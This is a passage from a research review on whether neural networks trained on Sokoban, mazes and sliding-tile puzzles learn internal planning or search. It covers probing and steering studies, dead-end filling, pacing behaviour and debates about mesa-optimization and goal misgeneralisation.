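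Training on more levels also helps agents in games that have little to do with planning. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of 16 video games. Agents overfitted small sets badly and needed up to 10,000 levels to do about as well on new levels as on training levels. In many of the games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding levels also improved performance on the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues likewise attribute this improvement to a natural progression from easier levels to harder ones. But they designed the games mainly to test visual recognition and quick reactions, so better generalisation from more levels does not by itself show that an agent is searching.

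Guez and colleagues also trained DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,1) to imitate an expert's moves, so neither network had to find solutions by exploring. On small training sets, both imitated the expert about equally well, but DRC(3,3) again did better on new levels. Its advantage in generalisation is therefore not just a result of better exploration.

These experiments barely test the prediction that variety favours search. Guez and colleagues measured how many levels their agents solved, but did not compare the internal computation of agents trained on 1,000 levels and on 900,000. The levels also had limited variety, since they all came from the same generator, with the same board size and number of boxes, so an agent could learn whatever regularities the generator produces.

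### More boxes and more time

Guez and colleagues also tested agents trained on four boxes on levels with up to seven, using a board of the same size. DRC(3,3)'s solve rate fell by only 3.5 percentage points and stayed above 90%, while DRC(1,1)'s fell by 18.5 points. In the earlier study, the imagination-augmented agent's solve rate had fallen from 87% to 53%, and the standard network's from 60% to 23%.

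Extra boxes create new combinations of obstacles, so memorized complete solutions would help little. Good local rules could still work, because a convolutional layer processes a seventh box exactly as it processes the first. Larger boards are a harder test of whether an agent can work out longer routes, but the original network cannot run on them because its final part accepts only 100 squares. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues avoided this limit by using probes to read the agent's actions from its internal activity. Their retrained DRC(3,3) failed on a 16 × 16 level with a long zigzag corridor.

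Guez and colleagues gave five DRC networks up to ten thinking steps on the same 5,000 medium levels and measured a gain of about five points. Of the results, this looks most like planning. Bush and colleagues later confirmed that thinking steps help on both medium and hard levels, and in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues found larger gains on levels with longer solutions. But a local procedure like the dead-end filler's would also need more time on those levels, and the 2019 evidence is all behavioural and cannot rule out such a procedure.

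### Layers, parameters and computation

Guez and colleagues call DRC(3,3) the larger network and DRC(1,1) the smaller. DRC(3,3) has only 17% more parameters (about 2.04 million against 1.75 million) but uses roughly three times as much computation. Its better generalisation might therefore come from its extra parameters, its extra steps or both, and the 2019 experiments do not separate the two effects.

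Two experiments from September 2026 partly separate them. *Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers with no memory between moves on the unfiltered Sokoban levels. One agent applied the same block of layers up to 16 times before each move, stopping early if its choice of action had settled. A second had the same 0.5 million parameters but applied the block only once. A third used 16 different blocks, which gave it as much computation as the first agent's maximum and 16 times as many parameters. The single-pass agent learned almost nothing, while the looped agent solved about twice as many levels as the one with 16 blocks. In the other experiment, fixing the number of loops at four or eight substantially reduced performance, with the number of parameters unchanged. At least for this design, the number of computation steps matters more than the number of parameters.

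The looped agent also spent more computation on positions further from the solution. In episodes it solved, it averaged six loops with one push remaining and more than ten with 19 remaining. In failed episodes, there was no clear relation.

Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, held computation per move roughly constant and varied how agents used it. Their networks have L layers, each containing E units that work side by side. If a unit of width d costs C(d), the work per move is about

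W ≈ L × E × C(d)

so an agent with half as many layers can have twice as many units in each. With the smallest budget, the best agent that carried its memory from move to move had four layers. The best agent without memory had eight and earned much less reward. With larger budgets, agents with memory stopped benefiting from extra layers at two to four, while those without it were still improving at 16.

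The likely reason is that an agent with memory can continue a computation on its next move. Using probes, Anokhin and colleagues found that a two-layer agent began an episode with a less complete plan than a four-layer agent, then caught up within a few moves. Because the type of memory layer they used may have favoured the agents with memory, they repeated the comparison with simpler layers, where the only difference was a connection from the previous move's output. Extra layers again stopped helping sooner in the agents with memory. The number of layers in such agents limits how many steps of computation can take place before the first move, but does not strictly limit how many can go into a plan. The limit before the first move matters in Sokoban because that move can already be a mistake.

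The experiments still give conflicting results on whether repeated layers are better than separate ones. Repeated layers did clearly better in the looped transformer, but nine separate layers matched or beat three repeated ones in the 2019 agents. Training time may explain some of the difference, because DRC(9,1) also lagged at first and caught up later. Memory may also matter, because although DRC(9,1) doesn't repeat layers within a move, it runs the same nine layers again on the next move and continues from where it left off. The transformer with 16 separate blocks cannot do this.

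## What the Sokoban agents compute, and when in training it appears

The 2019 results could come from an agent that plans or from one that repeatedly applies a local rule. Two teams with one member in common later trained their own copies of DRC(3,3), the agent whose three memory layers run three times before every move, and examined the activity inside them. Both used the 900,000 unfiltered training levels. Bush and colleagues trained for 250 million steps, and their agent solved 97.3% of unseen levels from the same set. Taufeeque and colleagues trained for two billion steps and reached 99.3%.

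The longer-trained DRC(3,3) has 1.29 million parameters, about 30% more than the 0.99 million in DRC(1,1). The difference was 17% using the counts in the 2019 paper by Guez and colleagues, who confirmed privately that some of those counts were typographical errors. The larger difference makes size a somewhat stronger rival explanation for DRC(3,3)'s better generalisation.

### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or "never". The correct answers depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could determine them only after the episode had ended.

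The probes could decode both kinds of information from all three layers. Giving a probe the eight neighbouring squares as extra input hardly improved its predictions, which suggests that the network stores its plan for a square at that square. When the predictions are drawn on the board as arrows, they form connected routes from boxes to targets, and early in an episode they often amount to a complete solution. The routes for boxes contain far fewer mistakes than the routes for the agent. Bush and colleagues suspect that the agent plans the pushes first and then its own movements.

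Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar test on the hard levels, leaving out the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming. Their box probe had an F1 score of 86.4%, which requires finding most of the real cases and raising few false alarms. The probe identified at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened, although half of the unfiltered training levels have solutions of 30 steps or fewer.

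### How a plan forms

A tick is one run through the three layers. Bush and colleagues read the plan after successive ticks on levels they had designed for the purpose. Some routes grew forward from a box, others backward from a target, and several could grow during the same tick. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard method that searches from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet.

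The plans also changed. In one level, the shortest route for a box ran through a corridor, but pushing the box in would have cut the agent off from another box and its target. The plan followed this route at the first tick but shifted to a longer one over the following ticks. In another level, the planned routes for two boxes initially led to the same target, which was the only one the first box could reach. By the fifth tick, the second box's route led elsewhere. Bush and colleagues treat such revisions as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans.

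The process also works on boards unlike those in training, whereas stored solutions would not. When the researchers removed the player from the board, the network still connected boxes to targets, although in some levels the finished plan later vanished, which they could not explain. When they added a wall across a planned route mid-episode, the plan moved to another route.

These examples come from hand-made levels, so they show that the behavior is possible but not how common it is. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps across 1,000 episodes, the probes' F1 scores rose during the 15 extra ticks, which supports the claim that plans improve with computation. Taufeeque and colleagues found that plans became longer and more accurate. They also found a level in which the agent keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target until time runs out, so it does not always resolve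 such conflicts.

### Steering the agent

Bush and colleagues tested the agent's box routes the same way they tested its own path, using levels where a box could take a short or a long route to a target. At every step they edited the network's activity to mark the squares on the short route as "never" and to strengthen the first push of the long route. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Edits to the first, second and third layers succeeded in 56%, 73% and 81% of cases, compared with 32%, 31% and 4% for random edits, so the evidence is much stronger for the third layer than for the first.

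Taufeeque and colleagues measured a 49% success rate for box edits, or 82% by a generous count, using 24,000 data points from hard levels. These rates are for single pushes, not whole routes. When the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed that instead, so it evidently keeps recomputing its plan as it plays.

### Other networks and another game

Two further agents represented plans that edits could influence. After 100 million training steps, DRC(9,1), which has nine layers and runs one tick per move, solved 94.2% of unseen levels, and five thinking steps raised its success rate on medium levels by 5.3 percentage points. DRC(1,9), which has one layer and runs nine ticks per move, solved 84.9% of unseen levels and gained only 0.8 points from the thinking steps. In the nine-layer agent, probes could reliably decode the box plan only from layers 6 to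 8.

Bush and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that a ResNet, which has no memory between moves, refines its Sokoban plan from layer to layer. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own ResNet, and a probe with access to all its layers predicted box moves with an F1 of 84.5%, close to the figure for DRC(3,3). The ResNet's plan improved through the early and middle layers but not from one move to the next, because the network computes a new plan at each move. Memory between moves is therefore not necessary for representing a long plan, although the ResNet solved fewer medium and hard levels than DRC(3,3).

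In the other preliminary result, Bush and colleagues report that a DRC agent playing Mini Pacman, a small version of the arcade game, seems to plan only forward, over a horizon that varies. Sokoban has fixed targets from which an agent can plan a route backward, so planning from both ends may be due as much to the puzzle as to the network.

### When planning appears in training

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they measured how well probes could read the plan and how many more of 1,000 medium levels the agent solved with five thinking steps than without them. The two measures were strongly correlated. The thinking steps began to help reliably only once the final layer represented the plan well.

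Taufeeque and colleagues tracked the benefit of thinking time over a longer period of training, comparing eight thinking steps with none. Most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps, or 3.5% of training. On hard levels it grew slightly until about 200 million steps and then held steady, while on medium levels it slowly shrank. An earlier version of the study, *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, also reported a decline only on the easier levels.

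The researchers speculate that the agent learns better rules for when to take its time on medium levels, so forced thinking adds less. There is also less room to improve, since the share of medium levels the agent solved without extra time rose from 48% after 100 million steps to 77% after two billion.

In their 2025 paper on the same network, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the origin of one part of the mechanism, the competition between directions. Let s be the average strength of the connections by which a planned direction reinforces itself, and c the average strength of its connections to other directions, which is negative if the directions suppress each other. Their measure is

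(s − c) / (|s| + |c|)

The measure starts near −1, changes sharply after about 10 million steps and reaches +1 by 19 million, less than 1% of the way through training. It equals +1 whenever s is positive and c is negative, however small they are, so at 19 million steps the connections have the right signs but are still growing stronger. By the end of training, s is about 0.5 and c is about −0.2.

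In all of these measurements, planning begins to appear early in training, well before the agent reaches its best performance. The measurements do not show which levels are needed to produce it, because both teams trained on the same large set. No one has published the same internal analysis for an agent trained on 1,000 levels.

### Pacing

The agent sometimes walks in a loop at the start of a level without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points per step in the version of the game that Taufeeque and colleagues used. They suspected that training had encouraged these loops because the extra steps give the network time to extend its plan before it makes a push it cannot undo.

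The agent tends to push too soon. On levels that it solved with six thinking steps but failed without them, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early when it had no extra time. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post about the work, calls the network "greedy by default". Loops are also concentrated where a mistake would do the most harm. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a conference talk by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, reports that their median starting point is step 4.

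On hard levels, plans at the start of a loop had an F1 of 51%, compared with 68% at matching times in episodes without a loop. They then improved by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 outside loops. This comparison is weak evidence, because a worse plan has more room to improve.

Two interventions give better evidence that what the agent gains from these loops is time. Giving it six thinking steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the loops that would otherwise have occurred in the first five steps. Taufeeque and colleagues also waited until the agent was about to walk a loop, then held it still for as many steps as the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path it had taken after walking the loop, for 30 steps or more.

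The remaining experiment changed the training reward. The original agent cannot stand still, so the researchers trained new agents for 800 million steps with an extra action that does nothing. The penalty for moving was always 0.1 points, while the penalty for idling was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1, with three training runs for each value. The smaller the idling penalty, the more the agents idled and the less they walked in loops, while the total time spent on both stayed roughly constant. This trade-off would not be expected if the loops were accidents. The agents solved between 60% and 70% of medium levels.

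Training therefore encourages the agent to delay in whichever way loses the least reward. The pacing can be purposeful, as the paper calls it, without the network representing that it is stalling. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a loop reached an F1 of only 31%, compared with 13% for always predicting a loop. A habit rewarded in training would explain the results. Some of the loops are probably accidents, since a quarter of the early ones remained even after six thinking steps.

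### Path channels and the connections between them

Each memory layer stores 32 numbers for every square. A channel is one of these numbers taken across the whole board, and it can be read as a map. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by hand. They found 20 that mark where boxes will be pushed in a particular direction, 10 that do the same for the agent's movements, and 29 that combine several directions. They call these 59 the path channels.

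To check the labels, they repeatedly erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier moves, while letting the network recompute what it could from the current board. Erasing the path channels reduced the number of medium levels solved by 58%, compared with 11% for the other 37 channels. The number of channels does not fully explain this difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still caused a 41% reduction.

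Short-term path channels predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term ones predict moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channel stores the second push until the first happens, and the second push then moves to the short-term channel.

The network builds routes through kernels, small grids of weights that connect a square to its neighbours. For the direction "right", one kernel passes activity from a square to the square on its right, where a box would be after the push. Another passes activity to the left, so that a route can grow back from a target. Taufeeque and colleagues describe these plan-extension kernels as part of a learned transition model, a model of how each action changes the situation. This partial model captures the change in a box's position, while separate negative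 signals stop routes at walls and targets.

The same kernels can also undo a route. In one 20 × 20 level, a route growing back from the target reached a fork. The kernels that continue a route in a straight line are stronger than those that turn it, so the route went straight on, turned at a wall and then hit a second wall. The second wall produced negative activity, which spread back along the route and weakened it at the fork, until the other branch grew and connected to the box. When the researchers made the activity at the wall positive, the network planned a route straight through it. In a test drawn from 512 levels, similar edits prevented a route from being undone in 85% of cases for long-term channels and 49% for short-term ones.

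This also explains why the agent fails on large boards. The activity fades as a route gets longer, and on a 40 × 40 board a plan could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. According to the paper's main text, strengthening the connections by a factor of 1.4 let the agent succeed at that size, but the appendix gives the factor as 1.2 and shows that 1.4 can trap the plan in a loop.

### Two routes for one box

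Taufeeque and colleagues followed the whole process on a level with one box and two equally good routes. In the level below, drawn to illustrate this choice, the player (@) can push the box ($) down and then right to the target (the dot), or right and then down.

```
#######
#@    #
# $   #
#  #  #
#   . #
#######
```

1. Kernels that respond to the box and the target activate the path channels around them. Both routes become visible during the first move, and at the box's own square "down" and "right" are about equally active.
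2. Plan-extension kernels lengthen the routes from both ends. Straight kernels build each leg and turning kernels join the legs at the corner. Negative signals at the target and the walls keep the routes from going too far.
3. At the box's square, each direction reinforces itself and suppresses the other. The self-reinforcement happens to be stronger for "down", which breaks the tie. By the end of the second move, "down" has won.
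4. Plan-extension kernels spread the result along the route, strengthening the chosen plan, and the rival route fades.
5. After each push, the new picture of the board cancels the activity for the move just made, so the plan shrinks as the agent carries it out.

Without the competition in step 3, both routes stay active. To test what kind of route wins, the researchers started the network with two partly built routes for the same box, 13 and 7 squares long, each missing two squares. Both reached the target, but the longer one arrived with stronger activity and won. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, the short one won. The network normally picks short routes because they tend to connect first, and it does not appear to compare their lengths.

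### Whether this is search

Bush and colleagues describe the process as search. Their evidence is that, as plans form, routes grow from both ends and better routes replace bad ones. They infer from these revisions that the agent evaluates its plans. But a network that held only one plan and repaired it at each obstacle would produce plans that look similar as they form.

Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded in 2024 that the agents do not search, based on their stricter definition of search. They saw plans change over time but did not find two plans represented at once or a value attached to each. Their probes later proved imprecise, so they may have missed both.

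The 2025 analysis supplied half of the missing evidence by showing that the network represents rival routes side by side and has a mechanism for choosing between them. The evidence that it evaluates those routes is less clear. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activity in the path channels to a value function, an estimate of how good each action is, because targets raise it, walls lower it and the strongest activity wins. They also note that, unlike a value function, the activity does not reflect the penalty for each step, and that the competition favours some directions over others for no good reason.

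The wording has changed along with the evidence. The 2025 preprint was titled *Interpreting Learned Search*, while the version published at ICLR 2026 uses the term planning, and its abstract describes a "bidirectional planning-like algorithm". The published paper still matches parts of the network to the standard components of a search algorithm, so the new title is not a retraction. In their talk, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion, and said they had found "sort of a value function".

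The agent falls between the dead-end filler and the searcher in the earlier maze example. Like the filler, it removes routes by spreading the effect of a wall backward, but it can also choose between two open routes, which the filler cannot. The agent searches if a heuristic score is enough for evaluation, and even the 2024 definition allows heuristics and partial plans. The evidence does not show that it searches if evaluation means predicting how well each plan would turn out and comparing the results, because the agent can choose a 13-square route over a 7-square one when the longer route's activity arrives stronger.

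The same question affects the claim, made in both the published paper and the talk, that the agent is a real example of a mesa-optimizer, which by Hubinger and colleagues' definition must represent an objective internally. The path channels represent which pushes lead towards a target, but the preference for short routes exists only in how fast activity spreads. Taufeeque and colleagues also cannot yet explain how the agent decides to switch from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can change which plan the agent chooses, even when it doesn't affect which plan is best.

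## Mazes and sliding-tile puzzles

Mazes are easier to analyse than Sokoban because the solver only has to find a route, without coordinating boxes or avoiding irreversible moves. The researcher also controls how many routes there are. Maze experiments have mainly used transformers that take the maze as text input and recurrent networks that take it as an image.

### Mazes written as text

One team set out to find search in transformers trained on mazes. Its research plan, *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models*, listed ways a model might handle a fork, including discarding dead ends, following several paths in parallel and relying on memorised patterns. The team also thought it "fairly plausible" that the models would learn no systematic search.

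Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) reported the first results in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*. They described each maze as a list of connections between squares, in random order, followed by the start, the goal and the shortest route. A wall is a connection missing from the list. The transformers learned to predict the next token. In the tests they had to write the route themselves, and nothing prevented them from writing a step through a wall.

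The researchers concentrated on two models. The corridor model trained on mazes without forks, where each square connects to at most two others and the only decision is which way to set off. The branching model trained on mazes with many forks. The table gives the share of 6 × 6 test mazes in which each model wrote exactly the stored route.

| Test mazes | Corridor model | Branching model |
|---|---|---|
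| Corridors only | 38.3% | 38.7% |
| Forks, no loops | 24.2% | 82.4% |
| Forks and some loops | 24.2% | 70.7% |

The corridor model had learned to end its routes at the goal, but not how to get there. In mazes with forks and no loops, 94.5% of its routes reached the goal, but only 37.5% avoided walls. Even in corridors, it chose the right first step only 71.5% of the time, while picking a legal step at random would be right at least half the time.

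The table does not isolate the effect of the training mazes. The branching model also had 9.6 million parameters instead of 1.2 million, twice as many layers and more training examples, and it received feedback only on the route, while the corridor model received feedback on the whole text. The branching model's skill was also narrow: its training mazes were never dense beyond 6 × 6, and on 7 × 7 mazes with forks and no loops, its share of legal routes dropped from 84.0% to 29.7%.

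### When the map appears

Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained probes to read every wall of the maze from the activity at a single token, just before the route begins. In the branching model, the probes worked best at the second of its twelve layers. A wider comparison included five models that solved mazes well and had a map of the maze that probes could read with more than 90% accuracy. In four of the five, the probes read the map at the second layer. Other models performed well without a readable map, although the very best had one.

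Ivanitskiy and colleagues then applied probes to copies of the models saved during training. The branching model's map became readable fastest when its performance on new mazes was rising most sharply. The corridor model never developed a clear map. They call this suggestive but incomplete evidence that the map helps the model solve mazes, since both could improve together for some other reason.

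Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, tested this by editing the map. They trained two six-layer transformers of about 19 million parameters on loop-free mazes, some dense 5 × 5 and some sparse 6 × 6. The models differed mainly in how they encode a token's position in the text, and they solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. In both models, first-layer attention heads gather the two squares of each connection at the semicolon that follows it.

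The researchers found the entries of this map with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. One model had a single feature for each connection, while the other used two, a general feature for semicolons and a specific one for the connection. Spies and colleagues suggest that earlier attempts to edit such models along a probe's direction failed because of this split, since the edit would disturb both features.

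Switching on a connection's feature at every semicolon should make the model act as if the maze had an extra opening, and switching it off should make the model act as if a wall were there. The researchers tried each edit on 200 mazes. Adding connections worked more often than removing them. In the model with two features per connection, additions succeeded in 35% of cases and removals never did. The removal test required mazes with more connections than the model had seen in training, and the model could not solve any of these when given them as text. Yet it could sometimes use an extra connection that the researchers inserted internally. The model therefore failed on larger inputs partly because it had trouble reading long lists. The same problem may also have affected the branching model on 7 × 7 mazes.

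### Why a map is not a search

A map records which squares connect but does not contain a route, so a model that has a map must still choose a direction at the first fork. It could search, close off dead ends, or prefer the branch that points towards the goal. All three methods use the map, so editing it could change the result of any of them.

If a maze without loops already connects every square, any added connection creates a loop, and a model that switches to a new, shorter route has in effect preferred it to the old one. This hints that the model compares routes, but a tendency to head towards the goal could produce the same switch. The 2023 plan proposed a more direct test, which was to train probes to read whether each square lies on the model's future route. The two papers instead focus on how the models represent the maze and leave largely unexplained how they calculate the route.

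A six-layer transformer has too few layers to follow a 15-step path at one step per layer before it writes the first move, so it must either handle several steps at once or guess.

### Small mazes in training, large mazes in testing

*The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021) compared recurrent networks, which repeat one block of layers, with networks that stack different blocks, at total depths from 8 to 44 layers. At equal depth, the two kinds solved mazes almost equally well, and at any fixed depth both did worse on larger mazes. After training, however, researchers can add depth only to the recurrent network, by repeating its block as many more times as they choose.

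*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), by Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, trained recurrent networks on 9 × 9 mazes and ran them for extra iterations on 13 × 13 mazes. The sizes are in pixels, and a 9 × 9 picture shows only 5 × 5 squares with walls or openings between them. The network must colour in the pixels on the route, and it receives feedback only on the finished picture, not on how to find the route. Because every layer is convolutional, the same network accepts a picture of any size.

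The early networks could not use extra time indefinitely. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, found that after too many iterations their accuracy collapsed, a failure they call overthinking. They made two changes. The first, recall, shows the network the maze again at every iteration. If φ is the network's internal activity, x the maze and r the repeated block, the update changes from φₖ = r(φₖ₋₁) to

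φₖ = r(φₖ₋₁, x)

so the network cannot lose track of the maze. The second change concerns training. The network runs for a random number of iterations n, and training then treats the result as a new starting point and scores the answer after k more, with n + k at most 30. Since the network cannot tell how long it has already run, it has to learn a step that improves a partial solution at any stage. This partial-run score had a weight of only 0.01 in the maze experiments, with the rest on the answer after a full 30 iterations.

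On 59 × 59 mazes, networks with both changes solved 97% on average, and those with recall alone solved 83%. Networks without recall and ordinary networks without repetition both failed. The best networks also solved 74 of 100 mazes of 201 × 201 pixels, and 20 of the 26 failures had a single wrong pixel. Bansal and colleagues ran 2,000 iterations, equivalent to 10,004 layers, on a maze of that size and 20,000 iterations on an 801 × 801 maze. *NeuralSolver* (2024) later reported a comparable increase in size for another recurrent design, from 15 × 15 training images to 256 × 256 images, with little loss of performance.

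When Bansal and colleagues erased all internal activity in a network with recall after 50 iterations, it solved the maze again. When they instead swapped in activity from a different maze, the network went back to solving the original one. These results rule out memorised answers and suggest that the network follows a procedure that keeps correcting its output against the input.

A side experiment by Bansal and colleagues bears on the 2019 prediction that penalties on running time discourage general procedures. To encourage fast solutions, they tried a training score that weighted errors more heavily at later iterations. These networks solved 93.8% of 33 × 33 mazes but none at 59 × 59. They describe the result as preliminary, and it concerns how well a procedure extends to larger mazes, not whether it involves search.

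### Dead-end filling

The training mazes had no loops, so a network could solve them all by filling in dead ends, as in the earlier maze example, without comparing routes. Generalizing from 9 × 9 to 201 × 201 mazes is therefore weaker evidence of learned search than it looks. In the maze below, the digits mark open squares that are not on the route from S to G.

```
#########
#S..#..G#
###.#.###
#56...43#
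#4###2#2#
#321#1#1#
#########
```

Each digit shows the round in which dead-end filling closes that square. The first round closes the tips of three side corridors, and each closure exposes a new tip. After six rounds only the route is left. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026), a study of a different kind of maze-solving network, uses the same procedure as a reference. The paper explains that the procedure always works in mazes without loops because every square off the route belongs to a side branch, and filling closes each branch from its tips inward.

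A convolutional layer can easily compute each round of dead-end filling, and larger mazes need more rounds but no new rules. Extra iterations would therefore also help a network that only fills dead ends.

*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a short account of work at the research organisation FAR AI in early 2023, reports that a network trained by Bansal and colleagues' method seems to solve mazes by filling in the dead ends. The network was trained on 9 × 9 mazes, and the account plots its output over 40 iterations on a 33 × 33 maze. Negative values spread from the dead ends, and positive values spread from the start and goal. At a junction, the spread paused until all branches but one had settled. The junction then became positive if one of the settled branches was positive, and negative if they were all negative.

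The post calls the network "technically a learned optimizer", because it can connect any two points, but describes its range of goals as too narrow to help study more capable optimizers. The label also requires a broad definition of "optimizer", because the network never evaluates candidate routes. The evidence comes from interpreting one set of pictures, so a larger comparison was needed.

### Changing the mazes in other ways

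Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested two existing networks on mazes that differed from their training mazes in ways other than size. DT-Net is Bansal and colleagues' network. PI-Net, from another team, defines its answer as the state that further iterations would not change. Both had trained on 50,000 mazes, each 9 × 9 with no loops and the start in a dead end.

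| Test mazes | DT-Net | PI-Net |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9, as in training | 100% | 100% |
| Up to 99 × 99, otherwise as in training | 100% with 3,000 iterations | Less accurate above 59 × 59 |
| 9 × 9, start not restricted to dead ends | 72% | 94% |
| 9 × 9 with loops | Falls rapidly as loops increase | Almost the same fall |

The results with loops match what dead-end filling would do. A loop contains no dead ends, so dead-end filling leaves all of it in the answer. DT-Net also left loops in its answers, and running it for more than 30 iterations did not help. On 143,000 mazes with various sizes and numbers of loops, its output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including the wrong answers. PI-Net's output was often similar, but with some pieces missing.

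Dead-end filling can solve mazes whose start has several neighbours, but DT-Net failed on more than a quarter of the 9 × 9 mazes in that test, and its accuracy fell as the number of neighbours increased. Knutson and colleagues therefore conclude that DT-Net has learned only an approximation of dead-end filling.

They suggest that these failures may be cases of goal misgeneralisation, in which a network learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training. In every training maze, keeping all the squares that are not in dead ends gives the same answer as marking the shortest route, so training does not favour either rule. The finding also complicates the 2019 argument that a preference for simplicity favours search, because the simplest general solver for these mazes may be dead-end filling.

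Adding loops to the training mazes removes the dead-end filling shortcut. Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on 9 × 9 mazes after opening each remaining wall with probability p. A maze of this size has 16 such walls, so even p = 0.01 puts a loop in about one maze in seven. Training with this few loops greatly improved accuracy across the test mazes, especially for DT-Net, which may have switched to a different kind of procedure. But as loops became more common in training, the networks became worse at solving larger mazes, and the researchers could not match their behaviour to any known algorithm.

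The same study casts doubt on Bansal and colleagues' idea that their networks worked on large mazes because the networks' activity settled into a stable state. Between iterations 3,001 and 3,400, DT-Net's activity usually alternated between two states, including on 98 of 100 mazes of size 59 × 59, and its answers were still correct. PI-Net's activity always settled, yet it made more mistakes on large mazes.

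### Later work on mazes with loops

Maze-Hard, a standard test from 2025, asks for a shortest route through mazes that contain loops. It has 1,000 training mazes and 1,000 test mazes of 30 × 30 squares. According to *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026), three recent recurrent networks matched the stored route exactly in 74.5%, 85.3% and 86.7% of the test mazes, and the paper's own network did so in all of them. That network uses a wave of activity to carry out breadth-first search, which explores all squares at one distance before moving to the next.

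*Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) shows what a dead-end filler lacks. The paper's small solver learned to fill dead ends on mazes with a single solution, and in its original form it solved none of the Maze-Hard test mazes. The researchers then added a hidden layer that stores one number z for each square and repeatedly updates it:

zᵢ ← (sum of z over the open neighbours of i, plus 1 if i is the goal) / m

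Here m is a learned constant. The values settle into a pattern that roughly reflects distance from the goal, so the solver can use them to identify the shorter side of a loop. With this layer and 11 extra learned parameters, it solved 99.9% of the test mazes. This comes closer to search, because each option at a fork has a value that depends on where it leads. The result shows that stored distances are enough to solve the problem, but because the researchers chose the form of the update, it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce them.

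In *Continuous Memory Machines* (2026), a recurrent network is given a 39 × 39 maze and produces a complete list of moves at each of 50 internal steps. It got the whole route right in 61.6% of mazes, compared with 37.4% for its predecessor, and the best training run reached 90.7%. Its attention moves along the route as it works, which is a useful sign of step-by-step computation, but the network could do this without comparing alternative routes.

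Large language models can also solve mazes in pictures. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) reports 96% accuracy for GPT-5.5, but attributes it to step-by-step enumeration in text, which fails when the route is too long to write out in the space available.

### Sliding-tile puzzles

A sliding-tile puzzle is a square grid of numbered tiles with one gap. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the gap, and the aim is to put the tiles in order. As *PACE* (2026) points out, every move can be undone, so unlike in Sokoban, a mistake wastes time but never makes the puzzle unsolvable.

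The sliding-tile puzzle could make a good controlled test of learned search. Each position allows two to four moves, so the branching factor stays nearly constant while the researcher varies the solution length. The 3 × 3 version has 181,440 solvable arrangements, few enough to memorise, and the 4 × 4 version has about 10 trillion. The number of random moves used to scramble the tiles is only a rough measure of difficulty, because later moves may undo earlier ones.

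The available studies use little of this potential:

- *Self-Supervision is All You Need for Solving Rubik's Cube* (2021) trained a network on 100 million scrambles of the 4 × 4 puzzle, but every scramble had 80 moves, the most that any arrangement needs.
- *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2024) lets researchers vary the board size and, separately, the number of images that can appear on the tiles. It is a benchmark for how well reinforcement learning agents cope with visual variety.
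- *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) trained a transformer on a 2 × 3 board with altered moves and only 120 reachable arrangements.
- *Hierarchical Denoising For Multi-Step Visual Reasoning* (2026) comes closest to a controlled test. It sorts 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 puzzles by the length of their best solutions, then checks whether a model that generates video shows only legal moves and reaches the goal.

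None of these four studies reports testing whether the network forms an internal plan or compares alternatives. Studies that vary scramble length or board size and then look for search inside the network are hard to find.

The scoring can also reward a heuristic. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* bases its reward on Manhattan distance, the number of rows and columns between each tile and its proper place, and *Hierarchical Denoising For Multi-Step Visual Reasoning* includes the same measure in its score for partial progress. A network can often reduce this distance by looking only one move ahead. Finishing a puzzle usually requires moving some correctly placed tiles out of the way, so cases where the distance has to increase before it can decrease are the most informative.

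## Very deep agents trained on sparse rewards

Unlike the networks in the last section, which only had to work out a route, the simulated robots in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) also had to walk it. A four-legged "ant" or a humanoid has to reach a goal, often through a maze, and in other tasks a robot arm moves objects. Networks for such tasks usually have two to five layers, but Wang and colleagues used up to 1,024. New abilities seemed to appear suddenly at certain depths. One possible explanation is that the deeper agents had begun to search, since depth limits how many consecutive steps a network can compute before it acts.

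### Learning from every place the agent reaches

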